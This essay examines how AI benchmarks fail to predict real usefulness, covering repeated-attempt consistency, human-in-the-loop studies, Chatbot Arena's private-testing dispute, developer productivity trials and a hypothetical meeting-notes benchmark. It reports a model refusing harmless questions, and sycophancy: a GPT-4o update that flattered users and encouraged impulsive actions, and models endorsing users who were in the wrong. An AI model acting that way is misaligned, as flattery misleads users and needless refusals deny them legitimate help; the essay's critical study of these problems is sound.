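### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single attempt. Someone who wants a model to process thousands of invoices without supervision also needs to know whether it will be right every time, even when the wording changes slightly.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. They grouped 544 questions into 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants, and ran 18 models six times on every question. Their strictest measure estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

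For a single question, the chance that four attempts picked at random from the six are all correct is

(ways to choose 4 from the correct answers) ÷ (ways to choose 4 from all 6) = C(c, 4) ÷ 15

where c is the number of correct answers. Six correct answers give 1, five give 5 ÷ 15, or one third, and four give 1 ÷ 15. The score for the family is the four questions' results multiplied together. Suppose a model makes one mistake in the 24 attempts on a family. Its ordinary accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%, but its score for consistency is only 33%.

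| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five models with the highest consistency scores averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points behind on all 16. Similarly, implant users who score nearly the same in quiet can score very differently in noise. Refusals account for part of the gap between the two models. Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its consistency score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, as a user would.

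A model that was right 97.8% of the time would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time if its errors were random. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time because its errors cluster. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts and 97.5% correctly on all four, so it almost always either can or can't answer a particular question. Users can learn to avoid these failures, at least when the same question comes up again. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the study, scored 83.6% and 52.6% on the same two measures, so a single run is a much weaker guide to what it will do next time.

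Humanity's First Exam tests how models handle repetition and small changes of wording, which users encounter but standard benchmarks seldom measure. It doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. It also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. On the original questions in the final set, individual people working without a calculator or other aids were right 90.8% of the time, below the top models' accuracy on one attempt, and the researchers did not ask anyone to answer the same question 16 times.

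People also make different mistakes from the models. Across the full pool of candidate questions, people did best on questions about images (84%) and worst on maths and rule-following (76%). The models did worst on images (83%) and best on maths (98%), and 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Someone who judges a task by how easy it seems may therefore trust a model on the tasks where it is weakest.

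### When a person uses the answer

A chatbot's user has to describe a problem, read the reply and decide what to do. Most benchmarks leave this person out and give the model a complete, carefully worded question.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested how well people answer benchmark questions with a model's help. It used 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a benchmark that major developers report for their models. The 650 participants, recruited online, each answered some questions alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers also tested both models without a user, 50 times on each question.

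When the model could reply only with the letter of its choice, a common way to run the benchmark, its score differed from the score of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. When it could answer freely, as a chatbot does, the difference was 10 points. On maths, people using GPT-4o did significantly better than people working alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o by itself, partly because some users typed only part of the question. People using Llama did not do significantly worse than Llama by itself, partly because Llama made more mistakes and users sometimes caught them.

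The model's accuracy on a question did not predict users' accuracy well. The correlation across questions was about 0.45, so the benchmark explained about 20% of the variation in how often users got a question right. Random error can't account for the weak correlation, because the researchers calculated that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had been as accurate as the model on each question.

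Medical advice matters more than exam questions. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well people and software decide whether symptoms need an ambulance, a doctor or only self-care. Language models working alone were right 58% to 76% of the time, and laypeople 47% to 62%. Given these figures, one would expect a chatbot's advice to help many people.

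A randomised trial found that advice from ChatGPT did not help people choose the right level of care. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 people in Germany a real patient's written description of their own symptoms. Participants chose one of three levels of care, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and then chose again. Accuracy went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT, a difference of about two people in a group of 299, and rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada. Ada had been right on 19 of the same 27 cases (70%) in an earlier study, so its users ended up almost as accurate as the app.

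The unchanged result for ChatGPT could mean that its advice was poor or that people ignored good advice. Interviews with 24 other people, who used one of the two systems themselves, suggest why good advice might fail to help. Some found the amount of information overwhelming or the reply too generic, and some accepted a recommendation because it fitted what they already believed.

Participants in the trial saw a finished answer and could not ask follow-up questions. The prompt contained the full description of the symptoms, so nobody could leave out an important detail, as users did in ChatBench. A real conversation could therefore go better or worse. The trial ran in March 2024, and newer models are much more capable. The lesson about method still applies, because ChatGPT's own accuracy could not have shown how much it would help people. In both studies, testing the model alone left out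 the person using it.

### Where benchmark scores do follow usefulness

Despite these faults, when two models differ greatly, the more useful one generally scores higher on benchmarks. In ChatBench, testing the models alone identified the better one but greatly exaggerated its advantage. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points alone, but when people used the models, it led by 9 points if they could turn to the model straight away and 5 points if they first tried the question themselves.

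The maintainers in METR's study also judged newer models more favorably than older ones. Claude 4 Opus passed the whole process slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on quality. Acceptance seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This estimate is uncertain, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best available when released. METR regards benchmarks as one useful piece of evidence about progress.

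Stricter measures also tend to rank models in much the same order as simpler ones. In Humanity's First Exam, ranking the 18 models by consistency over 16 attempts instead of accuracy on one swaps only two pairs of neighbours. Cognition gives scores for six models on both FrontierCode 2.0 and the previous version, and the two sets have a correlation of about 0.9. The newer version mainly spread the models out, widening the gap between the top and bottom scores from 7.6 points to 21.6. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only six models and the same company wrote both tests.

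*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* offers a way to think about this agreement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the idea that several benchmarks of the same ability should agree with one another, and should agree less with benchmarks of other abilities. The simplest model assumes that each score reflects an underlying capability plus error. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two measures is

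r(A, B) = r(A, capability) × r(B, capability)

Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with general capability. They will correlate with each other at 0.81. If real usefulness correlates with capability at only 0.5, either benchmark will correlate with usefulness at 0.45. Adding a third and fourth benchmark that agree with the first two would make researchers more confident that they are measuring capability, but would not help them estimate the correlation between capability and usefulness. They can estimate that only by measuring usefulness itself, as METR's maintainers did for one kind of work.

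This also explains why a benchmark can work well for one decision and badly for another. A company replacing a two-year-old model with a current one can rely on a large rise in scores, much as surgeons in the 1980s could rely on speech tests to choose between single-channel and multichannel implants. Scores are less useful for choosing between two current models that are two points apart. If a person's involvement shrank that lead as much as it shrank GPT-4o's, less than one point would remain. How well each model suits the work, and how often it fails when a task is repeated, would probably matter far more.

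## Would asking users be enough to fix AI benchmarks?

If benchmarks leave out the person who uses the answer, developers could let users do the scoring. AI developers already collect far more user opinion than hearing clinics do. People vote on public leaderboards, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies, and report in surveys how much time AI saves them. All three sources provide information that testing a model alone can't, but all three have also misled people who relied on them.

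### Turning votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023, ranks language models by votes. A visitor types any request, reads replies from two unnamed models side by side, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Because visitors write new requests every day, developers can't train on the exact questions in advance, as they could with SWE-bench Verified.

Simply counting wins would favour a model that had met weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a rating so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

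chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

The curve has the same shape as the one behind the CIQOL questions, with an opponent in place of a question. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the odds are 64 to 36, and A's rating is 400 × log₁₀(64 ÷ 36) = 100 points higher. If B wins 60 of 100 votes against C, the same calculation puts B 70 points above C. A is then 170 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win about 73 of 100 votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two.

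That prediction can fail if people prefer A to B for its accuracy but C to A for its jokes, because no single rating can describe both preferences. Small gaps in ratings also mean little, since a model with a ten-point lead would win about 51 votes in 100.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests between 243 models. Their main complaint was that the operators let some companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

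Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because one of them will have been lucky. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but a company that can choose to publish the higher score still benefits from the noise.

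The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how much the simulated versions differ, which affects the result. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expected that gain to shrink as new votes came in.

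A rough calculation supports Arena when the versions are identical. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical copies will on average score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. If the versions differ, the gain can be larger, but part of it is real because the company has found the version that voters like best.

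How much that matters depends on whether pleasing voters makes a model better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests like those on the site. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model, not people, judges ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues report that its results track the site's ratings very closely, so the objection weakens their finding but doesn't refute it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern, that developers may fit models to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

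The data also went mostly to large companies. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes remove most of the luck, but each vote still shows only which of two replies someone preferred just after reading them.

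### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

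Training was part of the cause. Developers score a model's replies with several reward signals, then adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The assessment does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

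Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the new version because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

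The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, and a model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to earn one in the test too. An independent check needs a measure that the training did not reward.

Users' opinions also helped expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

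OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that it could block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results were good, and that it would give more weight to testers' impressions.

### Approval now and benefit later

Experiments have since separated what people like from what helps them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by showing that flattery was common. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When forum readers had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models told the writer otherwise in 51% of cases on average.

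They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a non-flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering model would probably have ranked above the other on a preference leaderboard.

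The experiment measured intentions just after the conversation, not whether anyone apologised. The researchers also couldn't know who was at fault in each real argument, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Flattering replies had larger effects in the other experiment, which used invented arguments in which readers had agreed that the user was wrong.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations. Those with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs, had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. This is only a correlation, and people choose which replies to rate, but a developer who trained on such ratings would be rewarding conversations that could disempower users.

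In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer. They adjusted the internal activity of one model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated the model from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

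In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Participants using the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. Their psychological and social health did not detectably improve over the four weeks.

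Helpfulness ratings were much steadier, with participants rating the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout. Asking "was it helpful?" therefore gave a more accurate picture than asking "was it engaging?", although the same people answered both questions at the same time. The results of a benchmark built on users' answers depend heavily on which question users are asked and when.

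### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A user's rating of helpfulness is still an opinion, and opinions about time can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They logged how long each task took, and most recorded their screens.

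Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also logged the times behind the 19% figure themselves. But they could not judge how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or vice versa, because they could do each task for the first time only once. Random assignment made that comparison possible.

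In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. These findings may explain why AI slowed them down. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter. The developers' estimates afterwards were close to their predictions, so their expectations may also have influenced those estimates, just as expectations influence how implant users rate their hearing.

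The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in time taken ran from 2% to 39%. It covered experts working on large projects they knew well, where an assistant can help least. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date.

### Measuring speed when nobody wants to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

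These figures probably understate the benefit, because developers had become reluctant to give up AI, so the trial was missing the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most. Some developers refused to take part, even though METR paid $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could no longer say how long a task had taken.

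In early 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The two estimates can differ because AI makes people take on jobs that would not have been worth doing before. If AI lets someone build a chart in one hour instead of ten, the speed-up on that job is tenfold, but the work adds little value if the chart isn't important.

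Even the lower figures may be too high. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the increase.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a way around the refusals. Everyone in the pilot used AI and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and the pilot used a single task with an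 easily measured result. But it gives someone choosing between two current models a relevant comparison, without requiring anyone to give up AI.

Developers' output offers a different kind of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data about models, computing power and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

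The slowdown of early 2025 therefore no longer applies to current tools, and developers who say that AI speeds them up are now probably right. But the trial still shows that developers' estimates of the effect can be off by about 40 percentage points, so a survey can't establish how large the gain is.

### What users can judge and what they can't

Users are the best source on what a system should be good at. Implant users in the CIQOL focus groups talked about tiring conversations and keeping a job, neither of which a word test measures. Someone who asks an AI system for a report may care most about how much of it they will have to check. Researchers can find this out only by asking, and users can answer without estimating anything.

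Users can also judge whether something went well once they have seen the result. A software maintainer knows within weeks whether a repaired bug has come back. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Researchers could ask the same people a month later what had happened. Immediate ratings can still help detect failures. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up may mean only that the reply was flattering.

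Whether people would choose a system again is most informative when they have to give something up to keep it. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, but some offered more than their whole salary, which suggests that many did not take the question literally. METR proposes taking the tools away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers have consequences. The developers who turned down paid work rather than do half of it without AI had already given up pay to keep using it.

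People don't always benefit from a model they choose again, though. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became more attached to the warm models even as the models became less engaging. This is a minor worry for a coding tool, but for a companion chatbot, a high rate of return could be a sign of attachment rather than benefit.

Accuracy needs an outside check because people often ask AI systems about things they don't know. In the German trial of medical advice, researchers needed an independent standard for the right level of care to see that ChatGPT had not helped people choose it. Measuring speed requires a comparison, preferably a randomised one.

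Effects on other people are the easiest to miss, because the user may never see them. Cheng and colleagues asked only one side of each quarrel about the AI's advice, and the other side might have rated it very differently. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar problem in work records from 718 companies. AI tools raised the productivity of people writing code, but after companies adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code, commented more, and sent a larger share of it back for changes. As a result, output rose by less than coding productivity. A survey of the people writing the code could show a large benefit but miss the extra work for their reviewers.

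## How can an AI benchmark be built from what users care about?

Users know best what they want from an AI system, but they can misjudge how accurate it is and how much time it saves. A benchmark built around them therefore needs both their priorities and an independent check on the results. AI developers could learn from the successes and mistakes of cochlear implant researchers, who have tried most of the steps this requires.

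Nobody seems to have published a comparison between cochlear implants and AI evaluation, so the one here is original and no critics have tested it. The nearest medical parallel is *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), which applies the idea of surrogate outcomes to health benchmarks and proposes testing AI in stages, like the phases of a clinical trial. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, come closest to a general procedure. They reviewed 28 cases from fields such as education, healthcare and software, and found that systems with strong benchmark scores often disappointed in use. They recommend listing the people affected and their goals, choosing what to measure for each group, working out how the system would change it, and following people over time. They illustrate this with a hypothetical coding assistant for 5,000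 engineers.

### Who chose the criteria of existing tests

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used economic statistics to choose the occupations in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the occupations within each that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. An average task would take an expert about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation grade the results by comparing a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

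Choosing occupations by GDP and wages suits OpenAI's aim of anticipating AI's economic effects, but it gives no weight to unpaid uses, such as understanding a diagnosis or helping a parent with a form. The professionals rated how representative each task was of their job, which doesn't show whether they want help with it. The tasks also come with complete instructions, whereas at work it often takes effort to find out what someone wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context.

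Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake. They work for SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm that expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where advanced models pay off quickly. Their benchmark covers 11 domains, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. The benchmark is a sensible way to track the most advanced models, but its criteria reflect where revenue may come from.

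HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, relies on physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes something a good or bad reply would contain and carries positive or negative points. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose a person with chest pain asks for advice. The reply earns 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, misses 5 points by not asking when the pain began, and loses 8 for suggesting a medicine without asking what else they take. It scores 2 out of 15, or 13%. If the ambulance advice were worth 20 points, the same reply would score 12 out of 25, or 48%.

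The weights therefore matter a great deal, and *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another. *GAPS* generates its own criteria automatically from medical guidelines, which provides a reason for each one but moves the choice of criteria further from patients.

Interview studies start with what users say. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 people in 159 countries. Their most common worry, at 26.7%, was that AI is unreliable, and one participant complained of a "fact-check tax". Participants answered in their own words, but the result only describes what people want and includes no tasks or score.

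| Project | Who decided what counts | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI, with professionals writing the tasks | Sectors' share of GDP and occupations' total wages |
| GDPx | Analysts at SemiAnalysis | Where they expect AI to earn most |
| HealthBench | Physicians | Their judgement of a good reply |
| FrontierCode | Maintainers of software projects | Whether they would accept the change |
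| Anthropic's interviews | Claude users | Their own hopes and worries |

FrontierCode comes closest to combining the two approaches, because maintainers have to keep working with the code they accept. But it covers only one occupation, and Cognition recruited its maintainers to write tasks, not to say which kinds of help they most wanted.

### Ask users, and people who stopped

A hypothetical company wants an AI assistant to record its meetings and write up the notes, and decides to build its own benchmark for choosing one.

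Benchmark design should begin with open questions to users, which led participants in the CIQOL focus groups to describe tiring conversations and worries about work. A good follow-up is to ask what the benefit would make possible. Many of Anthropic's participants first talked about productivity, and mentioned time with their families only when the interviewer asked why they wanted it. Someone who wants meeting notes so they can leave work on time will care about the total time the notes take, including checking them.

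The company should also interview people who tried an assistant and gave it up. CIQOL's developers left out people who had stopped using their implants. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap, because its participants had found AI useful enough to keep using it. Of those participants, 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they hoped for. The figure for everyone who has tried AI could be much lower.

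People who leave an AI system are easier to learn from than people who abandon an implant. Trying a rival implant would take another operation, while AI users can easily try another system. PYMNTS's *What People Actually Want From AI* reports that the average user already relies on two or three AI tools. People who have switched can say what the new system does better, but some switch for reasons unrelated to quality, such as price or an employer's contract.

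The interviews need to include people who never chose the assistant. A cochlear implant also affects the user's family, but mostly for the better, and the user bears the main risks. A notes assistant, by contrast, records everyone in the room and can assign a task to somebody who never agreed to it. In their coding assistant example, Mondal and Bhardwaj list junior, senior and security engineers, managers, and the people who will use the finished software. The company could interview ten people who use an assistant, ten who gave one up, and ten who only attend the meetings.

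Who conducts the interviews also matters. Anthropic says its researchers set the goals of a study and Claude drafts the interview guide, and Claude also sorted the answers into categories. Using Claude made it possible to hear from 80,000 people, but some may have been politer about AI because they were talking to one, just as implant users may have been politer to a surgeon. In a separate Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. A benchmark for public use would be more credible if an independent group asked the questions.

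### Turn the answers into domains

A cochlear implant has one main purpose, yet CIQOL uses six areas to describe its effects. AI has so many purposes that a single benchmark of "what users want" would mean little. In Anthropic's study, the most common wish, to do better work, was the main wish of only 18.8% of participants. The other eight categories ranged from 13.7% for personal growth and wellbeing to 5.6% for creative work. A company or research group should therefore build a benchmark for one use of AI.

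Averages also depend on who answers. About 38,000 of the 80,508 participants lived in North America or Western Europe, so those two regions would make up nearly half of a benchmark weighted by number of responses. People in North America and Oceania were especially likely to want help running their lives, while people in Africa and South Asia were especially likely to want to start a business.

Some of what users care about can't go into a benchmark. Over a fifth of participants worried about jobs and the economy, and testing a notes assistant can't show whether those fears are justified. Companies should still consider such worries when deciding whether to adopt a tool.

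Suppose the company's interviews point to two domains, commitments and readability. For commitments, the notes should record who agreed to do what and by when, without inventing anything. For readability, someone who missed the meeting should be able to understand the notes in two minutes. A few people also said they disliked being recorded. That doesn't belong in either score, but the company should keep a question about it. Dropping it would repeat the mistake CIQOL's developers made when they dropped the questions on work.

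The company should report the two domains separately as well as together. Assistant B scores 72 for commitments and 60 for readability, an average of 66. Assistant C scores 60 and 68, an average of 64. If readability counts double, C leads by 65.3 to 64. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that people who must choose a system need a single ranking, but they warn that adding scores together can conceal harm. A legal department and a sales team could reasonably choose different assistants from the same results.

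### Write tasks and a short questionnaire

The company can start from existing benchmarks. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that searches them for items relevant to a stated use, so people can see what those items test and what is missing. For meeting notes, the company would probably find plenty of clean transcripts but few recordings of people interrupting each other. It could record its own difficult meetings, with everyone's consent, and ask two people who attended each one to list the commitments made.

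A list of this kind catches only the mistakes its writers thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted errors into medical answers and graded the answers against HealthBench and two similar sets of criteria. Clinicians judged that many errors could change a diagnosis or treatment, yet the criteria often missed wrong doses and thresholds. More specific criteria helped when they covered the altered fact. An answer can therefore meet every criterion and still be dangerous. The company should have someone compare a sample of the notes with the recordings without using the list.

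*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, gives a conversation the lowest score if the assistant fails in certain serious ways, such as missing an emergency or inventing patient data, whatever else it does well. As another safeguard, the company could do the same when an assistant invents a commitment.

Unlike an implant user hearing a word list for the first time, an AI model can already have learned a published test in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) recommends unpublished tests with varied wording. PatientAgentBench instead applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation, so there are no answers to memorise. Even so, developers could train a model to meet those criteria without making it much better at anything else. The safest course is to keep the recordings private and replace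 some regularly.

The questionnaire should be short and ask about things users can judge. After a week with an assistant, staff could say how often the notes left out something they needed, how often they had to go back to the recording, and whether they would rather write their own. The company shouldn't train or adjust an assistant on these answers, because they would then no longer be an independent check. Unlike an implant, a chatbot can learn to please its users, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed.

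### Four meeting-notes assistants

The company now tests four assistants. Its old benchmark measured the percentage of facts in a clean transcript that appeared in the notes. To see which test better predicts usefulness, the company gives each assistant to teams in several departments and records how often people use the notes without correcting them. It assigns the assistants to teams at random and rotates them, so that no assistant gets all the easy meetings. Implant researchers can seldom rotate devices this way, because patients can't switch implants every month.

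| Assistant | Old benchmark | Commitments | Readability | New battery (average of the two domains) | Notes used uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 66 | 50 | 58 | 54% |
| B | 90 | 72 | 60 | 66 | 61% |
| C | 86 | 60 | 68 | 64 | 63% |
| D | 81 | 48 | 42 | 45 | 48% |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is +1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks, the formula is

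rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

On the old benchmark, assistants A, B, C and D rank first, second, third and fourth. Ranked by notes used without correction, they come third, second, first and fourth. The two sets of ranks differ by 2, 0, 2 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48 ÷ 60 = 0.2. On the new battery, the assistants rank third, first, second and fourth. The squared differences from the ranking by notes add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

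The old benchmark correctly ranks the worst assistant last, but it ranks the other three in reverse order. Assistant A includes nearly every fact, so it scores well, but its notes are long and people have to edit them.

The result favors the new battery, but four assistants are too few to prove that it works. They can be ranked in 24 orders, and 4 of those would give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a battery that ranked them at random would do this well one time in six. Even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24.

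The ranking by real use is uncertain too. If the company collected 200 notes from each assistant, the two-point gap between B and C could easily be due to chance. If another month of use put B ahead of C, the new battery's correlation would rise to 1.0 and the old benchmark's to 0.4. It would take about 4,500 notes from each assistant to distinguish 61% from 63% with reasonable confidence.

The company could learn much more from ten assistants, because a correlation of 0.8 across ten would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. It should include some assistants it had not examined when designing the battery. Otherwise it might adjust the criteria until they fitted the assistants it already knew.

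In the table, the readability scores rank the assistants in exactly the same order as the share of notes used uncorrected, while the correlation for commitments is only 0.4. Readable notes may be more useful, or people may correct confusing notes and send clear ones without checking them, even when they assign a task to the wrong person. The share of notes used uncorrected is itself a proxy, and a persuasive assistant could do well on it. The company should compare a sample of the uncorrected notes with the recordings, and ask the people named in them whether the tasks are right.

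*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* distinguishes assumptions that researchers can check with conversations from assumptions that need evidence about what happened afterwards. For example, researchers can check meeting notes against a recording, but however many test items they add, they need a later check to learn whether the right person did the task.

### Comparing systems and comparing patients

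The cochlear implant correlations in earlier research do not show how well an AI benchmark should predict usefulness. A correlation of 0.24 between speech scores and quality of life is measured across patients, who differ in their nerves, memory, health and expectations, all of which affect how they rate their lives. An AI benchmark compares systems instead, and a system's score is the same for all its users.

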